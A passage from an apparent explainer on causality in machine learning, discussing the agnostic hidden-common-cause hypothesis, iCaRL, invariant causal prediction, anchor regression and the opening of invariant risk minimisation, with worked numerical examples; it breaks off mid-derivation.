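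Jin and colleagues then tested the prediction that unlabelled inputs help mainly in anticausal tasks, which the 2012 analysis had tested on older datasets. Semi-supervised learning improved scores by an average of 0.04 points across 55 published results on causal tasks and 1.70 points across 50 on anticausal tasks (p = 0.011). The causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23, so their near-zero average combines sizeable gains and losses.

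They also studied domain adaptation, in which developers train a model on plentiful data from one environment and adjust it using a few labelled examples from another. They expected adaptation to work better on causal tasks because, if P(Y|X) is stable in those tasks, what the model has learned should carry over. The average gain was 5.18 points across 22 causal results and 1.26 points across 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023).

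This second result is ambiguous because the gain is relative to the same model without adaptation. A large gain therefore also means that the unadapted model had a lot of room for improvement in the new environment, which we would not expect if P(Y|X) were stable and the model had learned it well. Changes in the inputs could explain this, but then the size of the gain is weak evidence about the stability of P(Y|X).

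Both comparisons also mix different kinds of task. Many of the causal tasks require producing a whole text or structure, while the anticausal examples mostly require choosing a category. This difference could affect the gains regardless of causal direction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and unequal research effort may have affected the results.

Translation allows a fairer comparison, because either language can be the original. The experiment used six datasets, covering three pairs of languages in both directions, and measured how many bits neural networks needed to encode the texts in one language and then their counterparts in the other. By the independence principle, starting with the original should take fewer bits, and it did in five of the six datasets. For English originals with Spanish translations, for example, starting with the English took 2,080 kilobits,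 while starting with the Spanish took 2,427.

Coin flips would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so the count alone is not strong evidence. For two of the three language pairs, the shorter order reversed when the original language did. This is more convincing, because a general difference between the languages cannot explain it. For English and French, however, starting with English was shorter in both datasets.

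Jin and colleagues found a much larger contrast with artificial data. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then added noise to whichever version, original or encrypted, served as the effect. Semi-supervised learning added about 2 to 4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for translation quality, in the causal direction and 38 in the anticausal one. The choice of semi-supervised method may explain part of the gap, because it trained the model to restore corrupted text and the anticausal task required recovering clean text from noisy text.

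### Why classifiers fail if P(Y|X) is stable

People in any country would call a cow on a beach a cow, but classifiers have failed to recognise one. The reason for this failure is not obvious if P(Y|X) is the same everywhere.

One reason is that P(Y|X) refers to the whole image, while a classifier uses only the features it has learned. For features Φ(X),

P^e(Y|Φ(X) = φ) = the sum of P(Y|x) P^e(x|φ) over all inputs x with Φ(x) = φ.

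In the causal view, the pixels cause the label and P(Y|X) does not depend on the environment, but the mix of inputs that share a feature does. A sandy background could therefore indicate a cow more often in one country than in another, though annotators would label any single picture the same way in both. A classifier that has learned only backgrounds would then rely on a relation that changes between countries.

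With enough capacity and enough data from everywhere, ERM would learn the full P(Y|X) and avoid this. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss several ways ERM can fall short. For example, the training inputs may not overlap with the new ones. If no training picture shows a cow on sand, the classifier's response to such pictures doesn't affect the training error, so ERM gives no reason to expect the right answer.

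The model may also be too simple. Suppose Y always equals X² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line is X − 1/6, and its error in that range is at most 1/6. At X = 3, it predicts about 2.8 instead of 9. Someone who fitted a line to inputs between 2 and 3 would get a slope of 5 instead of 1, and might conclude that the relation between X and Y had changed.

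When a model has more parameters than training examples, many predictors fit the training data perfectly, and common training methods tend to find simple ones. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a case where predicting the label from its cause takes weights of about a million, while predicting it from its effect takes weights of a millionth or less. A method biased towards small weights will favour the effect, even though its relation to the label differs between environments. Similarly, a network may detect a large green area more easily than the shape of a cow.

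These explanations are plausible, but they make the causal view hard to test, because its defenders can blame almost any failure on too little data. Still, if they are right, the gap should shrink as training covers more environments. With camera traps, for example, the error rate at new locations should approach the rate at familiar ones as the number of training locations grows.

They also make the direction of causation less important. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen expect P(Y|X) to be stable only when X causes Y, but it is also stable when pictures are clear enough to determine their labels, whether the label means the annotator's answer or the animal in the field. In either case, someone with too few environments for ERM still has to find out which features to trust. Supporters of the agnostic hypothesis instead take the failures as a sign that images do not cause labels and that something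 hidden causes both.

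## The agnostic view: a hidden common cause produces both

Suppose a writer decides on a digit, writes it on paper and then ticks the same digit on a form. The decision causes both the image (the written digit) and the label (the tick). Altering either one afterwards does not change the other, so neither causes the other. Each still predicts the other well because they share a cause.

In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) propose the agnostic hypothesis that, in image classification generally, hidden causal factors Z produce both the input and the label (X←Z→Y). They call these factors Nature Variables. For a photograph, Z might include the kind of animal, its pose and the light. The image is then one view of these factors, and the label is another, more abstract one. They extend the idea to the rest of machine learning, including learning without labels,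 where the inputs may provide one view of the factors, or several if they include altered versions of the same data. Schölkopf, a co-author, had argued for the anticausal view nine years earlier.

The agnostic hypothesis is a definite claim about the causal graph, though its name can suggest otherwise. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns et al., 1994) uses "agnostic" for learning without assuming that the target has a simple explanation. Other researchers use it for methods that do not assume a particular causal graph.

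Lu and colleagues start by objecting to the other two views. Their objection to the anticausal view is that the learned mapping from images to labels depends on the distribution of images and is therefore unstable. But supporters of that view expect P(Y|X) to be unstable, which is why they correct for shifts in the labels. Lu and colleagues' objection to the causal view is that classifiers fail in new places and that tiny changes to an image can fool them. This is a better objection, but people give the same label to an image when the change is too small to notice. The failure therefore shows that the classifier has not learned the annotators' rule, and it may not tell us anything about the graph.

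### The arguments for a hidden cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events are positively correlated, then one causes the other or both have a common cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, 2020). Under this principle, the two events are independent once we know whether the common cause occurred.

Lu and colleagues argue that a hidden variable must cause both images and labels, because there is no convincing evidence that images cause labels or that labels cause images. But that lack of evidence does not rule out either direction, and there is no direct evidence for a hidden common cause.

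The list of options is also incomplete, because selection can create a correlation. Suppose a pool of pictures has equal numbers of cows and camels, with half of each on grass and half on sand. A curator keeps every picture of a cow on grass or a camel on sand, but only one in nine of the others. In the resulting dataset, 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. The background now predicts the label because the pictures were selected on a collider, the curator's decision, although neither background nor label affects the other and nothing causes both. Quantities that both rise over time, such as bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice, can also look correlated without any causal link.

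A common cause may not explain the whole correlation between its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary factory whose random process makes a chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant only when it makes the chemical, and always then. Starting the process causes both, but they remain perfectly correlated even when we know it has started. The entry treats most such cases as questions about where the common cause principle applies, rather than as refutations of it.

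The converse inference can fail too. Lu and colleagues find it reasonable that image and label are independent given Z, but a variable with this property need not be a common cause, as the encyclopedia's supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns. If an annotator forms an impression of an image and labels it from that impression alone, image and label are independent given the impression, even though the impression is an effect of the image.

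A second argument uses the idea that manipulating a cause changes its effect. Lu and colleagues observe that changing an image changes its label and that changing a label changes the image. Since causes can't run in a circle, they infer that a hidden cause produces both. *Causation and Manipulability*, another entry in the encyclopedia, explains that the idea about manipulation can be stated better in terms of interventions. An arrow in a causal graph represents a claim about interventions, and on that reading the hypothesis contradicts the observations meant to support it. If Z alone produced both image and label, changing either wouldn't change the other, as with the writer's form.

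Both observations can be true because they are about different labels. The intended digit causes the image, and the image causes the digit that is read from it, so explaining both observations requires no loop or further hidden cause.

They also appeal to Plato, who held that the changing things we perceive are projections of perfect, unchanging Forms. By analogy, an object's name and its image are projections of the same Form. This makes the hypothesis easier to picture, but it is not evidence about how anyone produced a dataset.

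Their last argument is that most image classifiers have two parts, one that extracts features and one that assigns a label. The first part would infer Z from the image, and the second would follow the causal path from Z to the label. This reasonably describes what an ideal classifier might do if the hypothesis were true. But engineers can build such a classifier for any dataset, so its design isn't evidence of how the data arose.

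### The other two views as limiting cases

Lu and colleagues claim that their hypothesis includes the other views as special cases. If the labels match Z with little error, they can stand in for Z and the problem is in effect anticausal, while it is in effect causal if the images match Z with little error.

To check this, let Z be 0 or 1. X copies Z with a 10% error rate, and Y copies it with a 5% error rate, independently of X. In the training environment, Z is 1 half of the time. The probability that X and Y are both 1 is then

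0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.43.

X and Y are each 1 half of the time, so P(Y=1|X=1) and P(X=1|Y=1) are both 0.43/0.5 = 0.86.

In a new environment, the error rates stay the same, but Z is 1 only 10% of the time. X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.09, while P(X=1) is 0.18 and P(Y=1) is 0.14. P(Y=1|X=1) therefore falls to 0.50 and P(X=1|Y=1) to about 0.64. Both conditional probabilities change, so this is neither covariate shift nor label shift. The table compares this with the cases where one of the copies is perfect.

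| Errors in copying Z | Chance that Y=1, given X=1 | Chance that X=1, given Y=1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in X, 5% in Y | 0.86 → 0.50 | 0.86 → 0.64 |
| 10% in X, none in Y | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| None in X, 5% in Y | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.68 |

The claim is therefore right about which probabilities are stable, but it does not extend to interventions, because altering a form does not change the image, even if the form is always correct.

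How small an error has to be also depends on how common Z=1 is. Suppose X still has a 10% error rate but Y is wrong only 1% of the time. P(X=1|Y=1) is 0.89 if Z=1 in half of cases, but 0.17 if Z=1 in one case in a thousand, because most positive labels are then mistakes. For a rare disease, a label that is 99% accurate may not be a good substitute for the patient's actual condition.

### Correcting for a shift in the hidden cause

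Suppose someone trains a classifier in the first environment, with errors in both copies, and then finds that X is 1 in only 18% of the new cases. The correct value of P(Y=1|X=1) for the new cases is 0.50. If they assume covariate shift, they will leave it at 0.86. If they assume label shift, the method of Lipton and colleagues will give a prevalence of 5.6% for Y=1, which makes P(Y=1|X=1) equal to 0.27.

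They could not have detected this from the training data. When Z was 1 in half of the cases, a 14% error rate in X alone or in Y alone would have produced the same joint distribution. The label-shift answer would have been right if only X had errors, and the covariate-shift answer if only Y did.

*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for hidden subgroups of patients whose frequencies differ between hospitals. It shows that both standard corrections leave an error that more data cannot remove. If the training data record each patient's subgroup, the solution is to apply the label shift correction to the subgroup instead of the label. In the example above, this lowers P(Z=1|X=1) from 0.9 to 0.5, so P(Y=1|X=1) becomes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50, the correct value.

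If nobody recorded the subgroup, the training data must include two further kinds of variable:

- a proxy, which is a noisy sign of the subgroup, such as a patient's region as a sign of income
- a concept that links input and label within each subgroup, such as a doctor's summary of an infection

When all the variables are discrete, the input and the proxy must also each have at least as many possible values as there are subgroups. Unlabelled inputs from the new hospital are then enough to work out the right predictor. This graph differs slightly from a pure common cause because the concept keeps input and label connected within a subgroup. But it is probably true of both that adapting to a change in the hidden cause may require measuring more than inputs and labels.

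### When the image also affects the label

The graph X←Z→Y has no arrow from X to Y to represent an annotator who labels an image by looking at it. *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds that arrow. In its graph, a hidden concept such as "waterbird" influences both the image and the label, while background and other nuisance factors influence only the image. The way images arise may change between environments.

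They prove that P(Y|X) is then unstable even if the annotators and the concepts stay the same. P(Y|do(X)), the distribution the label would have if someone set the image to a particular value, remains stable. Without the extra arrow, the hidden cause alone would produce both image and label, so setting the image would have no effect on the label. P(Y|do(X)) would then equal P(Y), which is stable but useless for telling pictures apart.

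Data on images and labels alone do not determine P(Y|do(X)) in this graph. Mao and colleagues therefore assume that each image can be split into factors that the annotator uses, such as the shape of a bird, and lower-level signals, such as patches of blue water. Their network combines a representation of the image with many other training images and averages the predictions, so that no single background has much influence. They report gains over standard ways of using the same representations of up to 25% on pictures of birds against misleading backgrounds and up to 8% on sketches of ImageNet objects. They acknowledge that it may not always be possible to split images this way.

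### How iCaRL looks for the causes

Lu and colleagues designed an algorithm called invariant causal representation learning (iCaRL). They assume that an image comes from several latent, or unobserved, factors. Some of these cause the label, while others may be effects of it or related to it only through other variables. The algorithm is designed to recover the factors and predict the label from its causes alone.

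To recover them, iCaRL trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. Training favours accurate reconstructions and numbers that stay close to a chosen distribution, the prior. In an ordinary autoencoder, the numbers may be mixtures of the true factors. For instance, if the prior for two factors is a round, bell-shaped cloud, rotating it leaves it unchanged, so the original axes cannot be identified from any amount of data.

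In iCaRL, the prior depends on the label and the environment:

P(Z|Y, E) is proportional to Q(Z) exp(T(Z) · λ(Y, E)).

Here Q is a fixed function, T(Z) is a list of k statistics computed from the factors, and λ(Y, E) is a list of k weights. The cloud's shape can now vary with the label and environment, and a rotation that leaves one shape unchanged will generally alter the others. An earlier method with this kind of prior required the factors to be independent given the label and environment. Two causes of the same label violate this requirement, because conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. iCaRL therefore computes some of the statistics with a neural network, which allows for such dependence. With unlimited data and under suitable conditions, the method provably recovers the factors, up to their order and a simple, possibly nonlinear transformation of each one.

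The next step is to find the direct causes of the label. Two factors that both cause the label become more dependent once it is known, and under the assumptions below, no other pair does. iCaRL tests every pair of factors for independence, with and without conditioning on the label, and selects the factors in any pair whose dependence increases. If the label has only one cause, no pair will show this increase, so iCaRL uses a separate procedure.

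Finally, iCaRL trains an ordinary classifier on the selected factors. The encoder can't be used on a new image because it needs the label as an input, so iCaRL searches for factor values from which the decoder produces something close to the image. It then classifies the image using the causes among those factors. Kilbertus and colleagues recommended the same kind of search for anticausal problems.

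The method relies on these assumptions about the graph:

- Every factor depends on the label, the environment or both.
- There are no causal loops.
- Given all the factors, the image is independent of the label and the environment.
- Given its direct causes, the label is independent of the environment.
- No further hidden variable confounds the factors, the label, the image and the environment.

The assumption about the image rules out a second hospital whose monitors give different readings for the same patient, unless the type of monitor is one of the factors. The assumption about the label rules out hospitals that grade the same scans differently. Lu and colleagues relax it slightly, requiring only that the average label for given causes stay the same. This stability allows the classifier to work in a new environment, but it does not follow from the agnostic hypothesis. Hidden factors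 could produce both images and labels everywhere even if the labelling rules differed from place to place.

The proof that iCaRL recovers the factors also requires at least k + 1 different combinations of label and environment, where k is the total number of statistics for all the factors. Each factor contributes at least two statistics, so ten factors require at least 21 combinations. Lu and colleagues used ten factors in their Colored MNIST experiments, but the data have only two labels and two training environments, which makes four combinations. The theorem doesn't cover those experiments, so good results there don't confirm that the method found the true factors.

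### How well it predicted

Lu and colleagues compared iCaRL with ERM, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and other methods on image datasets. In Colored MNIST (digits) and Colored Fashion MNIST (clothes), an artificial colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test. Random errors in the labels limit the achievable accuracy to 75%. VLCS is more realistic, with 10,729 photographs of five kinds of object from four sources, which serve as the environments.

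| Test accuracy | iCaRL | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 73.6% | 55.3% | 22.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 68.8% | 62.8% | 10.5% |
| VLCS | 81.8% | 78.1% | 77.4% |

iCaRL came first on all three, but some of the differences are less impressive than they look. On Colored Fashion MNIST, a variant of IRM based on game theory reached 70.2%, much closer to iCaRL than IRM itself. IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST had a standard deviation of 9.6 points between runs, which is more than its distance from iCaRL. On VLCS, the best of the other methods reached 78.7%.

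When the researchers varied one of the factors recovered for Colored MNIST, the digit changed shape but not colour, and when they varied another, only the colour changed. So iCaRL seemed to separate shape from colour, even without the guarantee.

An experiment with synthetic data went less well. It used the three-variable example X₁→Y→X₂ but passed X₁ and X₂ through a random neural network before the methods received them. In the test environment, iCaRL had a mean squared error of 28, against 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But Y had a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so always guessing zero would have given an error of about 1. When the methods received X₁ and X₂ directly, ERM and IRM made almost no error, while iCaRL's error was 1.00, no better than the constant guess. Replacing iCaRL's autoencoder with an ordinary one raised the error in the neural-network version to 1,175, so iCaRL's special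 prior clearly helped, but not enough to beat the constant guess.

None of these results is strong evidence for the agnostic hypothesis. The researchers designed the causal structure of the artificial datasets. VLCS consists of real photographs, but an improvement of a few points on it could have many explanations.

### Testing the hypothesis and finding Z

Lu and colleagues name no observation that would refute their hypothesis. Inputs and labels alone can't refute it, since all three graphs can produce the same joint distribution. Data from several environments don't obviously help, because the hypothesis allows for every outcome. A supporter can explain a stable P(Y|X) by saying that the images matched Z closely, and a stable P(X|Y) by saying that the labels did.

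Castro and colleagues' editing test would be more informative. If editing an image before annotation changes its label, a graph with only the hidden cause is wrong for that dataset. Defining Z to include everything visible in the image would avoid this objection, but the image would then match Z exactly, and the hypothesis would differ little from the causal view.

The hypothesis might still be useful if it led to ways of finding Z reliably. Lu and colleagues suggest that more diverse views of the hidden factors should give better estimates of them. They think this explains why it helps to train a network on several tasks at once, or on altered copies of each image. Some proofs show that several views can identify the factors, but they need strict assumptions, such as the factors being independent. Altered copies of one photograph also contain no new information about the scene. They may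 instead help because they teach the network which changes to ignore.

*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) gives a more precise result for problems where the inputs are meaningful variables instead of pixels. If one direct cause of the label is hidden, no method can identify all of the direct causes. But with enough interventions on the observed variables, the paper's algorithm can find the observed direct causes and the direct causes of the hidden one, which act as surrogates for it. For example, if smoking damages the lungs and lung damage causes breathlessness, smoking can be a surrogate for unmeasured lung damage.

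This result assumes that the hidden cause arises in the same way in every environment. If a factory in one city also damages people's lungs, smokers there will be breathless more often than smokers elsewhere. Without a measurement of lung damage, this looks the same as a direct change in breathlessness, and smoking no longer predicts breathlessness equally well in both cities.

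## Why predictions from causes stay stable: invariant causal prediction

If doctors measured lung damage itself, the direct cause of breathlessness, they should be able to predict breathlessness equally well in the city with the factory and in the other city. This requires damaged lungs to affect breathing in the same way in both places, but it doesn't matter what damaged them.

In general, an intervention elsewhere in a system should leave the mechanism that produces Y unchanged, so a predictor that uses all of Y's direct causes and nothing else should keep working. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces this idea to 1943 work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Haavelmo called the property autonomy, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls it modularity. Structural equation models have this property by construction, but for a real system it is an assumption.

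For a long time, people used the claim that predictions from causes stay stable only when they already knew the causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, instead looked for stable predictions to find the causes. Invariant risk minimisation grew out of their work.

### The three-variable example again

In the example X₁→Y→X₂, the noise in X₁ and in Y has variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Someone who has both inputs has two noisy readings of Y. X₁ misses Y by noise with variance σ², and X₂ misses it by noise with variance 1. The best linear predictor weights each reading in inverse proportion to its noise variance, which gives

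weight on X₁ = 1/(σ² + 1), weight on X₂ = σ²/(σ² + 1).

| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. The pooled data behave like a single environment with σ² = 15, which is where ERM's weights of 1/16 and 15/16 come from. (Arjovsky and colleagues print σ in these formulas where they mean the variance, σ². Read literally, their version would give weights of 0.24 and 0.76 in the first environment.)

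The pooled predictor was far more accurate in training than the causal rule that Y equals X₁, but even a mild intervention can reverse the order. If σ² is 15 and someone fixes X₂ at 0, its usual average, the pooled predictor's error rises to 28, while the causal rule's error stays at 15. Fixing X₂ at some other value k adds (15k/16)² to the pooled predictor's error, and this term grows without limit as k moves away from 0.

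The pooled predictor can also do worse than the causal rule when no one intervenes on X₂. If σ² falls to 0.1, X₁ predicts Y very accurately, and the causal rule's error is 0.1. The pooled predictor still relies mostly on X₂, so its error is 0.88.

### Testing every set of variables

The method of Peters and colleagues, invariant causal prediction (ICP), works as follows:

1. Choose a subset of the input variables and regress Y on it.
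2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the differences between Y and its predicted value) are the same in every environment. Reject the subset if they differ significantly, for instance at the 5% level.
3. Do this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Report only the variables that appear in all of the subsets that passed.

Suppose we change the example so that the noise in Y has variance 10 in both environments and only the variance of X₁ differs, at 10 and 20. With enough data, ICP rejects the empty set because the variance of Y is 20 in one environment and 30 in the other, and it rejects X₂ alone because the coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ differs slightly between them. It accepts X₁ alone, and also X₁ and X₂ together, since X₂ depends on Y in the same way in both environments. X₁ is the only variable in both accepted sets, so ICP correctly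 reports it as a cause.

If ICP runs each test at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported variable is a direct cause. This holds however many subsets ICP tests, because the set of true causes passes its own test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the accepted sets can't contain anything outside it. Wrongly accepting other sets can only make the output smaller.

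ICP often returns very few variables. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, under two conditions on the environments, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of Y and none of Y's direct or indirect effects. The direct causes are then the smallest invariant set, and intersecting the invariant sets finds them. If the environments differ too little, other sets pass as well. For example, if smoking damages lungs in the same way everywhere and only smoking rates vary, smoking alone and lung damage alone both predict breathlessness stably. These sets share no variable, so ICP returns nothing, even though it accepted the direct cause, lung damage. It also returns nothing when there is only one environment.

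### What the method assumes

ICP doesn't need to know which variables the interventions affected. It does need the environments to leave Y's own mechanism alone. Bühlmann explains that if they affect Y directly, usually no set passes and ICP reports no causes. This happens in the original three-variable example, where the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment, so even the regression on X₁ fails the test. (Invariant risk minimisation compares only the best predictors and not the noise around them, so it can accept X₁ here.)

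The direct causes can also fail the test if something hidden influences both them and Y, as *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) points out. Bühlmann adds that even then, ICP's output will, with high probability, contain only direct or indirect causes of Y, provided that no causal effects cancel out exactly.

ICP can also miss a cause because of the test it uses. A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals between environments. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, give an example where this fails. Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. The variance of X₁ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while the variance of the copying noise is 4 and then 1. The correct coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ is therefore 0.2 in the first environment and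 0.8 in the second. The pooled coefficient is 0.5, which gives residuals with the same distribution in both environments. The sets {X₁} and {X₂} both pass the test, and their intersection is empty, so ICP fails to identify X₁ as a cause. A slower version, which Peters and colleagues also describe, would detect the difference between environments because it predicts each one from a regression fitted to the others.

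Peters and colleagues ran simulations with 100 different set-ups. ICP kept the rate of false causes at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some set-ups. ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 set-ups, but LiNGAM, a competing method, was best in 54.

Gene deletion experiments are a stricter test. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate that two genes can be equally correlated with a trait even if only one of them changes the trait when deleted. Bühlmann describes applying ICP to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. The two environments were 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples that each lacked one gene. ICP found only eight significant causal links, and held-out deletions confirmed six of them as strong effects. The other two may also be real, because the check did not count weak effects. Eight mostly correct suggestions can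 help a biologist choose which experiment to run next, but a predictor that ignores nearly all the genes would not be useful to them.

### Predicting in a new environment

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, adapted the search to prediction. They relax covariate shift by assuming that the distribution of Y is stable given some subset of the inputs, rather than all of them. Their method tests subsets for invariance, as ICP does, but then chooses the subset that predicts best on held-out data from those that pass. If all the training environments are identical, it uses every variable, while ICP uses none.

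In the modified example, where only the variance of X₁ changes, the pair X₁ and X₂ passes the invariance test and has an error of 0.91, against 10 for X₁ alone, so the method chooses the pair. Predictions from the pair may fail if X₂ depends on Y differently in a new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that training data can't show whether the invariance extends to a new environment, so they have to assume that it does.

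If the assumption holds for a set S, they prove that predicting from S alone minimises the worst-case risk over all environments that share the same distribution of Y given S. In the linear case, this predictor's error is the noise in Y, which is the same in every environment. In one of the allowed environments, all the other variables are noise unrelated to Y, so no predictor can do better there. Every other predictor's worst-case risk is therefore at least as high.

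The direct causes of Y are such a set as long as nothing intervenes on Y. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) cites a stronger result by Meinshausen for linear models. If interventions can set every variable except Y to any value, the causal predictor is the only one that minimises the worst-case risk. As in the three-variable example, any weight on an effect of Y makes the worst-case error unlimited, and so does a wrong weight on a cause. Bühlmann therefore suggests thinking of causality as the solution to a worst-case prediction problem.

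### How strong the shifts have to be

Both proofs allow shifts strong enough to make the effects of Y useless for predicting it. If the shifts are milder, a predictor that uses effects can perform better than one that uses only causes, both in the worst case and on average.

The three-variable example shows how mild a change must be for the pooled regression to remain more accurate than the causal rule. Let σ² be 15, and suppose that a new environment adds a constant c to X₂, as a badly calibrated instrument might. The regression remains more accurate until c reaches 4. If the new environment instead makes X₂ noisier, the regression remains more accurate until the noise variance rises from 1 to 17. For someone confident that the instrument will drift by no more than 2, the regression is the better choice, because its worst-case error is about 4.5, against 15 for the causal rule.

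Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, make the same point about cows and camels. Suppose that 95% of the animals stand on their usual background in one training environment and 70% in the other. An invariant predictor ignores the background because it is a more reliable clue in one environment than in the other. This is the right choice if every cow in the next environment stands on sand, but it can lose accuracy wherever more than half of the animals are on their usual background. Such mild shifts may be one reason causal features have not generally performed best in tests on real tabular data.

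Using only the causes can also be better on average, not only in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a model in which the strength of the link from Y to its effect is random in each environment. If the link is as likely to be positive as negative and averages zero, pooling the data never beats the causal predictor on average over new environments. If the average isn't zero, pooling can do better unless the link varies enough between environments. The link between cows and grass is probably of this second kind, since it varies but rarely reverses.

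Anchor regression, which Bühlmann describes, is a compromise between the two predictors. It splits the squared error into a part from the average error in each environment and a part from the scatter around that average, then multiplies the first part by a number γ. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression, and larger values protect against larger shifts. Each γ is provably best for a precisely defined range of shifts. The method depends on the environments having different averages. In the three-variable example they differ only in variance, so anchor regression would return the pooled predictor for every γ.

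### The difficulty of the search

With 30 input variables there are more than a billion subsets to test. Peters and colleagues made the yeast analysis manageable by first selecting ten candidate causes for each gene and then testing sets of at most three, which leaves 176 sets per gene. This only works if the initial selection keeps the true causes.

Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has a best linear predictor that is non-zero and the same in two environments. A method that always decided this quickly would also quickly solve a huge class of other problems, including logic puzzles that the proof translates into searches for invariant sets. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof assumes that all the variances and covariances are known exactly, so collecting more data doesn't help. The problem remains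 hard even when all the best invariant sets make the same predictions, so that there is only one right answer to find.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some problems have structure that makes them easier. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) assume that, apart from noise, the label depends on whether several yes-or-no rules all hold. They can then test the rules one at a time, so the running time no longer doubles with each extra variable. Zhang and colleagues keep the general linear model but calculate limits on how stable whole families of subsets could be, which lets them discard many subsets without testing each one. Their method can prove that the set it returns is the best by the method's own score, although this kind of search may still take exponentially long on a hard problem.

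Simulations in *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) show that the shortcut of adding one variable at a time, always choosing the one that improves stability most, can lead away from the causes. Suppose one region gets 1 tonne more wheat per hectare than another because of extra rain, but loses 0.9 tonnes because its farmers use less fertiliser. The yields differ by only 0.1 tonnes. Accounting for rain alone leaves a gap of 0.9 tonnes, and accounting for fertiliser alone leaves a gap of 1 tonne. The gap disappears only when both are included, so adding either cause by itself makes stability worse. In the simulations, restarting the search from other random orders did not fix the problem.

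Even a fast search over subsets of the input variables would be of little use for photographs, because the variables are pixels, and no pixel is a cause in the way that rain or lung damage is. Lu and colleagues explain that each observed variable may mix causes of the label with its effects. For example, if X₁ is a cause and X₂ is an effect, a sensor might report X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂. Both readings contain X₂, so no subset of them isolates X₁, but half their sum equals X₁. A method for images therefore has to construct stable features from the pixels instead of selecting a subset of them.

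## How invariant risk minimisation works

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to extend ICP from named variables to pixels. It trains a neural network to compute features from the image and requires the relation between those features and the label to be stable.

IRM doesn't need a causal graph. Arjovsky and colleagues consider this an advantage, since some stable relations are hard to draw as causal graphs. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature in the same way in every laboratory, but it is unclear which causes which.

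Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, minimising the error in the worst training environment amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training errors. This simpler method therefore has the same problem as ERM. In the three-variable example X₁→Y→X₂, the worst environment is always the noisier one, with σ² = 20. The method fits only that environment and gives X₂ a weight of 20/21, more than the 15/16 it gets from ERM.

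### The definition of an invariant predictor

IRM treats a network as two steps. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and a final classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write w∘Φ for the two together. The predictor w∘Φ is invariant if, in every environment e,

w minimises R^e(w∘Φ) among all classifiers that use the features Φ.

In other words, someone who had data from only one environment, and who had to use these features, could not improve on w there.

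For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best prediction from a set of features is the average of Y given those features. (If Y is 0 or 1, this average is the probability that Y is 1.) The definition is therefore equivalent to

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is equal in any two environments where the feature value h occurs.

The background of the cow pictures fails this condition, because the share of cows among the sandy pictures differs between the two countries.

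Passing it is not enough to make a feature useful. A representation that outputs the same value for every image passes whenever the average label is the same everywhere, and it predicts nothing. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training error:

- minimise the sum of R^e(w∘Φ) over the training environments, choosing both Φ and w
- subject to w being optimal for Φ in each of those environments

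The condition also applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment. Features that reveal which hospital a scan came from can satisfy the condition, because the two hospitals then share no feature values to compare.

This is a two-level optimisation problem. To check whether a single Φ is allowed, we have to find the best classifier for it in each environment, which is itself a training problem. Training changes a neural network's representation thousands of times, so solving the problem exactly is impractical.

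### From a constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from being optimal in each environment. The total to minimise becomes the sum over environments of

R^e(w∘Φ) + λ · (penalty for w and Φ in environment e).

The number λ sets how much invariance matters compared with accuracy. With λ = 0 this is ERM.

To find a suitable penalty, they start with squared error and a linear classifier, where w is a list of weights on the features. The best weights in environment e then have a formula:

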